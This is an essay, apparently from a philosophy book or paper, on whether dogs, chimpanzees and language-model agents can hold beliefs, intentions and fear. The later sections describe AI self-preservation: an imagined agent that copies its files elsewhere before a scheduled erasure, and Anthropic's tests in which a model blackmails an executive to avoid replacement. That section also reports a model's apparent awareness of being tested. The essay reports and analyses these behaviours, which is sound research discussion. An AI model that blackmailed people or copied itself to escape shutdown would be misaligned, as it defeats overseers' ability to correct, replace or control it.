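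Davidson claims that we get the idea of a mistake by comparing our responses with somebody else's. The three-year-olds fit this claim rather well, since disagreement made them doubt themselves but conflicting views of the same rewards didn't. The apes showed the opposite pattern and behaved more like Ludwig's man on the hillside, who could discover his mistake without anyone else.

### Better clues and worse ones

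Checking again is sensible when two pieces of evidence are equally good, but when one is better, a rational creature should go with it. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda follow the better evidence. A chimpanzee got a clue that food was in one of two boxes and chose a box. It then got a clue in favour of the other box and chose again.

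Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes the procedure of the first two experiments. In the first, the strong clue was a view into the box through glass, and the weak clue was a rattle when the experimenter shook the box. In the second, the strong clue was a rattle, and the weak clue was traces of food behind the box. So the chimpanzees couldn't succeed in both experiments just by trusting their eyes over their ears. According to *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, fifteen chimpanzees took part, and in both experiments they changed their choice significantly more often when the weak clue came first.

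The researchers compared this behaviour with a Bayesian model. Suppose a rattle makes the food three times as likely to be in the left box as in the right, and a glimpse through the glass makes it nine times as likely to be in the right box as in the left. If the clues are independent, the combined odds are three to one in favour of the right box, whichever clue comes first. A chimpanzee that starts with the rattle should therefore switch after the glimpse, and one that starts with the glimpse should keep its first choice.

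This calculation represents only boxes and food, not the chimpanzee's earlier belief or the fact that this belief was false. An animal that remembered both clues, forgot its first choice and picked the more promising box would behave exactly as the model predicts, without noticing that it had changed its mind.

The next experiments make the chimpanzees look more discriminating, but they don't remove this difficulty. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes one in which the researchers added a third box with no clue and then took away the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue, so they hadn't discarded it when they got a better one. In another experiment, they were more likely to change their choice when they heard a second piece of food drop into a box than when the experimenter shook the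 same box twice, so they evidently weren't just counting noises.

### The stone and the leaf

The most interesting experiment used what philosophers call an *undermining defeater*, information that removes the support for a belief without supporting any alternative. If you believe it is raining because you hear water on the roof, and then find out that a neighbour is hosing his gutters, you have lost your reason for thinking so, although it may still be raining.

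A chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and chose that box. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. In another version, the chimpanzee saw food in a box through blurry glass and chose that box, and the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple on it or a clear screen. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports that 22 chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen.

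The leaf is a good control because it is no more use to a hungry chimpanzee than the stone. The animals therefore weren't just losing interest in a box after finding something inedible in it. They seem to have connected the stone with the noise.

Engelmann describes the chimpanzee as thinking about what it used to believe and why its evidence no longer counts. His colleague Hanna Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that responding to reasons reflectively means being aware of why one holds a belief, and that the experiment is evidence of this ability. But the chimpanzee might have had a simpler thought, that the stone made that noise and the food may be in the other box. This thought would lead to the same choice without being about beliefs.

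Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* contrasts reflection with the behavior of an amoeba, which responds to evidence in a sense when it follows chemical signals to food but does not think about that evidence. The chimpanzees clearly have some of what the amoeba lacks, since they can respond differently to the same rattle after seeing a stone. Christopher Krupenye, an animal cognition researcher at Johns Hopkins University who was not involved in the study, told the magazine he accepts that the chimpanzees reflect but is agnostic about the content of their thoughts, which may be mainly pictures.

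The experiment counts against Davidson on either description. If Engelmann is right, chimpanzees can think about their beliefs, so the concept of belief doesn't require language. If the simpler description is right, chimpanzees still form a view about where the food is, keep it when the evidence against it is weak, and give it up when the reason for it disappears. We call a person's view a belief largely because she treats it this way. A defender of Davidson can reply that chimpanzees respond to evidence without having the idea of truth, and therefore believe nothing. But that reply relies on Davidson's premise that believers must have the concept of belief, which the experiment doesn't support.

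The 2026 abstract also describes a social experiment, again with 22 chimpanzees. After a chimpanzee had chosen a box, a competitor chose the other one. The chimpanzee could tell whether the competitor had seen any evidence, but couldn't always see that evidence itself. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when it was the other way round. This suggests that O'Madagain's apes may have ignored their partners because they trusted what they had seen, rather than because apes don't care about disagreement. But the result was only just statistically significant, and the comparison changes both the chimpanzee's evidence and the competitor's. An animal that gave up its guesses easily and kept to what it had seen would produce the same difference, even if it paid no attention to what the competitor knew.

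### Where a mistaken man will look

On the strictest reading of Davidson's requirement, a believer must understand that a belief can be false. Psychologists usually test children for this understanding with a story about two dolls, Sally and Anne, which *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves it to her own box. The child has to say where Sally will think the marble is.

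Apes can't answer this question in words, so Krupenye, Kano and colleagues looked for the answer in their eye movements in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016). They showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a film in which a man sees someone in a King Kong costume hide in one of two haystacks. Kong then moves to the other haystack. Some apes saw him do this while the man was watching, and others saw him do it after the man had gone. In both versions Kong leaves altogether while the man is away, and the man comes back to look for him. The right answer was therefore the second haystack if the man had seen Kong move, and the first if he hadn't.

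Of forty apes, thirty looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached, and twenty of these looked first at the one where he wrongly thought Kong was. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten. In a second film, Kong stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes. Of the 22 apes that looked at a box, 17 looked first at the correct one, which would happen by chance less than one time in fifty.

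The evidence is mixed. Apes had previously failed several tests that required them to show their understanding by choosing food, and monkeys had failed two tests that recorded where they looked. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) found that apes as a group passed a helping test that one-year-old children can pass. Krupenye and colleagues suggest that the apes' understanding may be implicit, or less flexible than ours.

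The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an explanation that didn't depend on what the apes knew about the man. He wore a bright green shirt in the second film. When the shirt reappeared, it might have reminded the apes of the box that had held the stone when they last saw it, and so drawn their eyes there. To test this, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017), in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, made a version of the film that replaced the man with a green semicircle and Kong with a grey triangle. Only 22 of 43 apes looked at either box, and 14 of these looked first at the box Heyes's explanation predicted, which could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that cues like the shirt were not enough to explain the original result.

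The numbers support this less firmly than one might expect. Fourteen out of 22 is 64 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in the haystack film. The better evidence against Heyes is that about half the apes looked at a box when they saw the shapes, while almost three quarters did when they saw the man. Seeing a man look for something made them anticipate what would happen next, but this alone doesn't show that they thought he had a false belief.

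The apes may instead have relied on a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Krupenye and colleagues admit that this rule could in principle explain the results of every test in which an object changes place. They don't think it explains the rest of the evidence, including signs that apes can use their own experience of looking through an opaque-looking object to judge whether somebody else can see through it. The rule would also work well for people most of the time. But a person can say what Sally thinks and explain how she came to think it, while an ape that has only the rule would have no view about what she thinks.

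If apes understand false beliefs, Davidson is wrong that the concept of belief requires language, even on the strictest reading of "concept of belief". Roskies makes the same point about fifteen-month-old infants, who in one study seemed to expect a person with a false belief to act on it. If the infants and the apes are only following a rule, Davidson can keep that premise, though on this reading two-year-olds remain a problem for him.

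Krupenye's apes anticipated someone else's mistake, and Schleihauf's chimpanzees corrected their own choices. Davidson's idea of objective truth covers both, since a person who has it knows that she can be wrong in the same way Sally is. He can also point out that none of these experiments shows an ape applying one idea of a mistake to both itself and others. Such behavior would be harder to explain by separate habits, one for dealing with boxes and another for predicting people.

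### A mistake about tomorrow

The experiments weaken the general argument for denying that the dog under the chair could be afraid his master would beat him. Some creatures without language keep or give up a view depending on the evidence for it, which is good reason to say they have beliefs. But results from chimpanzees and monkeys don't show how this dog understood the hat.

These experiments do not show that any of the animals has beliefs about tomorrow. In each one, the animal had to work out where something was, what it had just seen or what someone was about to do. A chimpanzee that is wrong about a box can find out by opening it, but nobody can find out that he is wrong about tomorrow just by looking today.

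Davidson's interest in surprise suggests one way to look for such a belief. Suppose von Savigny's dog refuses his dinner, and the next morning his master walks past him and waters the roses. The dog stares at him, goes to the cupboard where the stick is, and comes back. He seems surprised, and if he is surprised that morning and not the next, he may have been expecting a beating on that day in particular. But his surprise shows only what he expected by the time morning came, not what he expected the evening before. In the same way, when the mice avoided an arm of the maze at nine o'clock, that didn't show that they had expected anything at eight.

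A better test could be modelled on Schleihauf's stone. Suppose the master leaves the stick by the door in the evening, as he does before a morning beating, and the dog refuses his food. The master then beats a carpet with the stick and puts it back. If the dog now eats, but keeps fasting when the master only picks the stick up and puts it back, the dog has apparently given up an expectation about the morning before morning came. He would have done so because he had learned what the stick was for, as the chimpanzees learned what had made the noise. The test would still need separate signs for the two days, like the stick on the table and the stick on the shelf, to show that the dog had expected the beating tomorrow and not the day after.

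## What the three views imply for machines that use language

Wittgenstein's dog cowers and hides, but he has no word for tomorrow. A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, can produce the sentence "I am afraid that he will beat me tomorrow" and explain how tomorrow differs from the day after, but it cannot cower or hide, and nobody has ever beaten it. If only the lack of a word prevents the dog from fearing tomorrow's beating, a language model should be able to fear it. Hardly anyone believes that it can, so comparing the two is a good way to find out what each view of the dog requires.

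A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or part of a word, that might come next. Its developers adjust billions of numbers in the model, using an enormous quantity of text, until its predictions are good. They then adjust the numbers further so that the model produces text that people rate highly or that solves set problems. To answer a question, a program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, says that the larger systems nevertheless appear to do much more than predict the next word.

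An *agent* is a language model inside a program that treats some of its output as commands. If the model produces a command to open a file, the program opens it and adds the contents to the model's text, and the model continues from there. An agent can work this way for hours, writing and testing software and keeping notes in files. Someone might start one in the evening on accounts that have to be ready by nine the next morning.

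### Wittgenstein on machines

In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his students at Cambridge in the 1930s, Wittgenstein considers the question "Is it possible for a machine to think?" The trouble, he says, is that "a machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as if we had asked whether the number 3 had a colour, and not that we don't yet know of a machine that can think. Somebody might have asked a century earlier whether a machine could liquefy a gas, but that question only had to wait for engineers to build one. Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025), in *Between Wittgenstein and Turing*, observe that at first glance the question about thinking may still appear to be about what AI systems will be able to do in future.

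*Empirical Investigations*, by Livengood and Sytsma, quotes another passage in which Wittgenstein compares this with the question of whether a machine can have toothache. He expects us to answer that it can't. That answer isn't a discovery, since we haven't examined many machines and found no toothache in any of them.

In §359 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and remarks that the human body comes as close as anything to being such a machine. In §360, somebody protests that a machine surely can't think. Wittgenstein replies that this isn't an empirical statement, because we say that something thinks only if it is a human being or like one. He adds that we also say it of dolls, and probably of ghosts.

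None of this rules out a thinking machine. Whether a machine could think depends on what counts as being like a human being, and Wittgenstein doesn't give a list. A chatbot closely resembles a human being in conversation but in hardly any other way. When somebody objects in §282 that a pot in a fairy tale can see and hear, he replies that it can also *talk*, so he seems to regard speech as part of what makes the story intelligible. But he then asks whether we have a clear picture of the circumstances in which we would say that a pot had talked. He also says that we use the word "pain" in a secondary way when we apply it to dolls, and that this use depends on our using the word for people.

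We can't explain what it means for a machine to be afraid by saying that it has the same thing we know as fear from our own case. Wittgenstein answers a similar suggestion about a stove in §350. He compares this to explaining "It is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock. We know what it is for two clocks in Vienna to show the same time, but nobody has told us what would make it the same time on the sun.

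Our use of words can change, though, and our use of "He isn't an automaton" clearly has. Wittgenstein thought this sentence could give very little information to somebody who meets the man in ordinary circumstances. Today it might be welcome information to a woman who has spent a month writing to a stranger on the internet, because the stranger could be a machine.

### The oak that talks

Malcolm, who gave the example of the dog barking up the wrong oak, also imagined an oak that talks. The words "There is a vixen in the neighbourhood" come from the tree, and when we ask what a vixen is, a definition follows, then definitions of "female" and "fox". Malcolm held that "no amount of intelligible sounds coming from an oak tree" could make it even probable that the tree had thoughts or sensations. We know that a child who has learned the word "red" is applying it correctly because she looks at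 the red ball, points to it and goes to get it. A tree can do none of these things because, Malcolm thought, it lacks the human form.

Laurence Houlgate replied in *Mind* in 1968 that we can pick things out with words alone. Someone taking a colour blindness test, for example, can identify the red ball by saying that it is the one on the left. Likewise, if the words "There is a vixen standing behind you" came from the tree, and a vixen was there, the tree would have picked her out. Houlgate also thought that Malcolm made too much of the human form, since puppets have it too. He thought the important question is whether a thing can do something intentionally or unintentionally, and a tree drops its fruit in neither way.

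Houlgate's tree is more impressive than Malcolm's because its output depends on where the vixen is. A chatbot that receives only text is more like Malcolm's tree. It can define "vixen" as well as anyone, but if a vixen walked into the room, its output would stay the same until somebody typed that a vixen was there. A model that also receives camera images is closer to Houlgate's tree.

Malcolm's reason for ascribing thoughts to dogs also gives some support to ascribing them to machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)*, he thought that some animals take enough part in our language for us to ascribe thoughts to them by analogy. If someone tells Rover to get the rabbit in a field, he might chase it and ignore a squirrel. An agent does something similar when its user tells it to delete the drafts in a folder and it leaves the signed contracts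 alone. It has no more of the human form than the oak has, but it can follow an instruction. If it also deleted a contract, we would want to know whether it had done so unintentionally, a word Houlgate thought did not apply to trees.

### Whether language is enough

Lingualists hold that thought requires language, but it doesn't follow that everything that has language can think.

On Frey's version of the view, language is almost enough for belief. If believing something means holding a sentence true, then a system that affirms some sentences and rejects others fairly consistently is a better candidate than any dog. Frey used a tractor's need for oil to argue that needs don't give a thing interests, but the example would have been harder for him to use if the tractor could discuss that need.

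Davidson required more than fluent conversation. In 1987 he imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces his exact physical double. The double walks home, greets his friends in English and seems to continue his philosophical work. Davidson denied that it would have any thoughts, because it had never learned its words through contact with the things they refer to. By this reasoning, conversing well isn't enough to show that a chatbot thinks, even though it does very well on his list of things the dog would need to know about trees.

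Unlike the double, a chatbot has a history with words, though an odd one. Davidson's triangulation requires two creatures that respond to the same object and to each other. When a woman types that there is a lion outside, she is responding to the lion, but the model is responding to her sentence, so the object they share is the words on the screen. On a strict reading, a model trained only on text could have thoughts about the word "lion" but not about lions.

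Someone could object that many of the people who wrote the text had seen lions, so lions are among the distant causes of what the model produces. Davidson can't easily dismiss this because, as Ludwig showed, bringing in a second creature doesn't settle how far back along a chain of causes we should go. Most of us also know about Napoleon only from what others have written. But we learned words like "man" and "hat" from people who could point to examples, and a model trained only on text never learned any word that way.

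In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this difference with an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, and a very clever octopus listens in. It learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and takes the place of one of the correspondents. The deception works until the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be unable to help, because it had learned the form of the messages but not what they were about. A present-day chatbot would readily give such advice, so the example no longer works as a prediction, though one can still hold that the advice means something only to the person who reads it.

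Davidson also required a believer to have the idea of a mistake. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) gives an example that looks like what he had in mind. If ChatGPT attributes *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell and you tell it that Gareth Evans wrote the book, it acknowledges the error, thanks you and changes its answer. This is a little like the couple who disagree about where the coin is. But if it did the same for everyone who contradicted it, right or wrong, it would be like a chimpanzee that changed boxes as readily after seeing the leaf as after seeing the stone. We would also want to see it refuse to give way when the person correcting it is wrong.

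Agents come much closer to meeting Davidson's demand. Suppose a programmer reports that her program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. The agent runs the program and replies that it crashes only when the apostrophe comes first. She tries a few names and finds that the agent is right. Both have responded to the same fault and to each other, and either could have been wrong, because what the program does doesn't depend on either's opinion. Davidson's view implies that the dog has no thoughts, but it may also imply that this agent has thoughts about apostrophes. He could still deny this, but he would need a reason other than the lack of a shared object.

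### What the sentence shows

On the intermediate view, we may ascribe a thought to something only if its behaviour could show that it has that thought rather than a similar one. Von Savigny's dog had to fast and drink to show whether it had today or tomorrow in mind. A chatbot can mark the difference with one word, which it can use just as easily about visits, taxes and the weather.

A chatbot will produce "I am afraid that he will beat me tomorrow" when a user wants a story about a prisoner or a translation from German, and a minute later it will produce the opposite for somebody else. The sentence specifies tomorrow rather than the day after, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot is afraid or only writing about fear. This doubt didn't arise for the dog because he can't pretend, which is one reason his cowering was such good evidence of fear.

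Patricia Hanna's argument about pain applies here too. We can take "I'm in pain" to mean what it does because people also cry and moan, and the same goes for "I'm afraid" because they also tremble and hide. A man who can move only one finger because of illness can still tell us he is afraid by typing it. But he belongs to a species whose members tremble and hide, and he did so himself when he could, so his typing adds to a repertoire we already know. The chatbot never had the rest of that repertoire, unlike the dog on his short chain, who has it but is kept from showing it.

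The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023) that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrate this with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the others try to guess it. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object needn't have chosen one. If we return to the same point in the game and ask again what the object was, it may name another that fits all its earlier answers equally well. Shanahan has also argued, drawing on Wittgenstein, that our talk of belief ordinarily applies to creatures who share a world with us, and that a bare language model doesn't.

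Treating a chatbot as playing a character works well for fear. An actor can play a frightened man while feeling calm, and a chatbot's frightened character needn't have even a calm actor behind it. The comparison works less well for intentions once the character can do things. An actor playing a burglar normally only pretends to steal, but if he really takes the silver, he has stolen it, even if he was in character. Shanahan and his colleagues warn that a chatbot playing a character who wants to survive could do as much harm as someone who really wanted to.

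In §207, Wittgenstein describes a people who behave intelligibly and seem to talk as they go about their lives. When we try to learn their language, we find no regular connection between their sounds and their actions. Yet the sounds matter, because if we gag one of these people, his actions fall into confusion. Wittgenstein thinks the regularity needed for what we call a language is missing.

Agents often write out their reasoning as they work. If an agent worked badly when we stopped it from doing this, that wouldn't show that the writing expressed its thoughts, since Wittgenstein's people also work badly when gagged. For the writing to express its thoughts, it must also fit what the agent does. If the agent writes that it will leave the contracts alone, for example, it must generally do so. We can check this by looking in the folder where the contracts are kept, whereas we can compare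 a chatbot's words with little except other words.

### Inner states or successful prediction

Mentalists who accept a dog's beliefs for different reasons may disagree about a machine. Fodor, Carruthers and Armstrong think that beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour in a certain way. A dog's brain has much in common with ours, so when he behaves as if he believed something, he probably does. A language model may produce what a believer would write through a quite different process, so on their view we would have to look inside it. Stich's problem with Fido was that nobody could put into words the content of the states that functioned as his beliefs. A chatbot presents the reverse problem, because it produces plenty of content in complete sentences but leaves us unsure whether any state inside it functions as a belief.

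If successful prediction is enough, as Dennett thinks, the case for the machine is much better. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the suggestion that a language model is like a library, which passes on what its authors meant and means nothing itself. *Novel reference* is the difficulty for this view. Suppose an agent discovers a new fault and calls it "the Tuesday bug" for the rest of its report. No author in the library meant anything by that name. Lederman and Mahowald argue that we can explain novel reference more easily by ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by describing its workings. They conclude that *interpretationists*, who hold views like Dennett's, should count this as evidence that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions.

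In "What Does ChatGPT Want?", Simon Goldstein and Lederman consider desires, again as interpretationists. If we suppose that a chatbot wants to help the person asking, we can predict that it will answer the question, correct the spelling and suggest a cheaper train. People who know how models work sometimes say that it only wants to predict the next word, but that tells us very little about what it will do unless we already know which word is coming.

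The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed the cautious term *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief that it will rain if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it will rain. The term leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he also encourages researchers to describe the internal workings of AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. Such descriptions might eventually satisfy Fodor as well as Dennett.

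Cappelen and Dever go furthest. They hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with human beings, and they don't rely on interpretationism or any other theory of mind. They start from what they regard as a simple observation, that if we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells us that it is Paris. The rest follows by steps that they think we would accept for anyone else:

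- Whatever reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and whatever knows something believes it.
- Answering is an action, whatever acts has intentions, and whatever has intentions has goals.

They claim only that each of these inferences is reasonable unless we have strong evidence against it, not that the connections hold by definition.

Cappelen and Dever's strongest arguments are against quick dismissals. Showing that a chatbot predicts text doesn't show that it *only* predicts text, just as the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player doesn't show that he is only a basketball player. Silly mistakes don't prove that a chatbot has no mind either. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that we have no minds because we can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago.

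The weak point is the starting observation. Dog owners also thought they could see that their dogs felt guilty, until Horowitz varied which dogs had eaten the food and which were scolded. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recommends that scientists who study AI learn from research on animals, and this seems a good place to start. We also need to separate what words mean from what somebody means by them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) mentions a doctor who misspeaks. The doctor's words still mean something, and a nurse could act on them. Similarly, the words "Paris is the capital of France" on a screen can have their usual meaning and be true, but that doesn't settle whether anyone has told us anything.

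### Belief, intention and fear

Suppose our agent, working on the accounts in the evening, finds a notice that the company will erase its machine at six tomorrow morning. It first copies its files to another machine. If the erasure is set for the day after tomorrow instead, the agent waits until the next night to copy them. If it finds a message cancelling the plan, it doesn't copy anything. The agent's behaviour varies with what it has read about the erasure, and we wanted the same kind of variation from von Savigny's dog, with the stick on the table or on the shelf.

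There is a fairly strong case that this agent *believes* the company will erase the machine tomorrow. It picks up the news from a notice, a message or a remark in a calendar, and it may respond by copying files, warning its user or doing the long job first. An ordinary back-up program also copies files on time, but only because somebody set the timer. By Starzak and Newen's standard, the agent's state is well decoupled. Anyone who holds the intermediate view should accept that the agent has the belief, and so should Dennett, but Fodor would still want to know what was going on inside the agent.

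An *intention* has to last, and chatbots have very little time in which to keep one. If an ordinary chatbot writes "I'll look into it tomorrow", nothing will happen tomorrow unless somebody types something. The computer scientist Cal Newport, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, complained that ChatGPT keeps "no persistent state" and has no memory of past conversations. That was fair to say of early chatbots, but an agent working overnight can keep to a plan, and when one way of copying the files fails, it can try another. This looks a little like Wittgenstein's cat stalking the bird.

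The plan may still count as the agent's even though it survives only as a note in a file. Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark argued in 1998 that a forgetful man's notebook can serve as his memory if he always consults it. The agent works on the accounts only because its user told it to, but that doesn't rule out an intention. Rover meant to catch the rabbit, though he went after it only because someone told him to.

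Cappelen and Dever's argument supports saying that the agent is afraid the company will erase the machine tomorrow only in the sense in which we are afraid that the shop will be shut, which needn't involve any feeling. In a footnote, they remark that it would be natural to add emotions to their account, but they don't work out how. It isn't easy to see what the missing step would be, since a chess player may want to win and believe that she is about to lose without being afraid.

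The scientists who disagreed about fear in rats would doubt for different reasons that the agent feels fear. It has no amygdala, no cortex, and none of the deep brain regions from which Panksepp thought the feeling of fear arises. It may have the concept of fear that Barrett describes, and it at least uses the word fluently, but it has no racing heart to apply the concept to. LeDoux's demand for a verbal report oddly favors the agent over the trembling dog, because only the agent can supply one. Presumably he would not accept the agent's report, and he would be right, but then the words alone can't be what makes a person's report good evidence.

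However long an AI agent works, we should expect it to write sentences about fear whether or not it feels anything, because it learned to write them from people who were afraid or who made up characters who were. Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that we won't know whether AI systems will have experiences until after we have made thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is open to dispute.

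Still, we can describe conduct that would count for more than the sentence. A frightened man does his other work badly, keeps going back to the notice, and takes time to settle down after hearing that the danger has passed. If an agent's work on the accounts deteriorated in this way, although it had already copied the files and nobody had asked it to play a part, we would at least have something besides its words to explain. A sceptic would point out that the agent's developers trained it on novels, which are full of people who behave like that.

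## What experiments show about beliefs, fears and intentions in language models

Researchers can read and alter the numbers inside a language model, so they can try to test whether a state we might ascribe to it affects what it does, beyond producing the sentence that reports the state. Nobody can run a test like this on a dog by removing only his fear and seeing whether he still hides under the chair. If the state does affect what the model does, the model might still feel nothing, but if it doesn't, the report is our only evidence for the state.

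### Looking for a belief

A language model turns each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers. It revises these lists in a series of steps called layers, using the earlier words each time, and predicts the next word from the last word's revised list. A *probe* is a separate, much smaller program that classifies the sentence as true or false from one of these lists, without receiving the sentence itself. To build one, researchers run the model on many statements they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and adjust the probe until it classifies them accurately.

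Suppose each list had only two numbers, so that we could plot every statement as a dot on paper. If the true statements lay mostly on one side, we could draw a line between them and the false ones, and judge a new statement by which side its dot fell on. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but the simplest probes work the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about.

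In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell built probes that sorted statements as true or false with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained a "not", and added some that did, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had learned to detect something other than truth, perhaps something like how often people mention Paris and the capital of France together, which is the same whether or not the sentence contains a "not".

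Burns and colleagues had tried another method, which looked for a state that behaved consistently, since a model that believes a statement should disbelieve its negation. Researchers can use this method without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is either even or odd, and a model's beliefs should reflect that. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations. They think this is because too many things besides belief are consistent in this way. For example, if most Westerners believe that Paris is in France, most also disbelieve that it isn't.

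Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings fit together logically, and don't change when we say the same thing in other words.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for cities, numbers and everything else.
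- Use: the model draws on the state in working out what to produce.

The probes that failed on negations did badly on coherence, and their accuracy didn't carry over to new kinds of sentence. But a probe could meet the first three standards without finding a belief. We might tell from the mud on a dog's paws that he had been in the rose bed, and be right every time, even if the mud had no influence on what he did next. In the same way, a probe may find information that the model carries but never uses.

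To test whether an agent uses a state, we have to change that state. Suppose an agent reads in a memo that the accounts are in the blue folder, although the company's other documents, like those of most companies, put them in a folder called "Finance". If a probe's reading matches the memo, the probe is detecting more than what people usually write. If the agent then opens the finance folder when we reverse the state the probe reads, without changing the memo, the state has affected its conduct. The evidence would be stronger if the agent also told a colleague the wrong folder and left the blue one out of its backup, since a belief should affect more than one kind of action.

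Herrmann and Levinstein wanted to look inside models partly because models showed so little behaviour that could serve as evidence. In 2024 they could fairly write that language models don't plan far ahead and only output probabilities. Agents now work for days at a time, so some of the better evidence of belief comes from their behaviour.

### Replaced by five o'clock

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a set of tests titled "Agentic Misalignment". In one group, a model handling a company's email could blackmail someone to prevent something that was about to happen. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's account, according to which models from every major developer tested showed at least some willingness to do harmful things of this kind. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic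 reasoning" rather than confusion or error.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, describes two versions of the story. The model plays Alex, an AI system that manages a company's email. In one version, Alex reads that a new AI system will soon replace it, and that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer in charge of the change, is having an affair. In the other, Kyle is about to restrict what Alex can do, and the restrictions begin in seven minutes. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed Kyle in 22 per cent of runs of the replacement story. In the other runs of that story, it typically noted that it lacked evidence, or that none of the emails needed an answer.

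Alex does more than produce a sentence about being replaced, because it sends a blackmail threat that it would otherwise have no reason to send. But the replacement is hardly more distant than the master's raised hand, so the blackmail does not show that Alex is afraid Kyle will replace it at a certain time. Anthropic makes the same distinction, noting that its blackmail tests involve an imminent action and that one could imagine a model acting against a danger that was not yet imminent. To find out whether the date matters, we could move the replacement to five o'clock tomorrow, or to the day after, and change nothing else. We could also give Alex two remedies, as von Savigny's dog has, one that works at once and one that takes a night, and see whether it chooses between them according to the date.

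Even then, we might not need fear to explain the behaviour. An agent with a job will fail at it if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this whether or not it minds being switched off. We can separate these explanations by varying the threat and the job independently. If Alex stops blackmailing Kyle when it learns that its successor will carry on the same work, it was protecting the work. If it blackmails him anyway, being replaced seems to matter to it in itself.

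The scenario also reads like a thriller, with a secret affair, a panicked executive and a clock at seven minutes to five. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may simply be continuing a predictable plot. We could test this by keeping the situation but making the details dull, so that Alex's hold over Kyle is an irregularity in a parking claim. We could also ask the model to continue a story about a human clerk who is about to lose his job and finds the same emails. If the clerk turns to blackmail as often as Alex does, the plot probably explains much of the behaviour, and we have learned little about Alex.

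The finished version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed Kyle in this scenario. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, it showed too much awareness that it might be in a test, so they used an earlier version. Because the finished version may have suspected a test, its restraint doesn't show that it was calm about being replaced.

### Turning desperation up and down

Sofroniew and colleagues mainly studied the model's internal activity. They chose 171 words for emotions, including "afraid", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one, in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text. They call the resulting pattern for each emotion an *emotion vector*.

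These patterns respond to more than emotional words. The "afraid" pattern was active when a user wrote that someone was breaking into her flat and her phone was almost dead, although she didn't say how she felt. When the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, the emotion readings changed too.

While the model processed the replacement story, the researchers then strengthened or weakened one pattern by about a twentieth of the usual size of the model's internal activity.

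| Change to the model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" strengthened | 72% |
| "Calm" weakened | 66% |
| "Desperate" weakened | 0% |
| "Calm" strengthened | 0% |

They also measured the patterns without altering them, in six versions of the blackmail test, each run fifty times. The "desperate" pattern was more active in the versions that led to more blackmail, even before the model began its reply.

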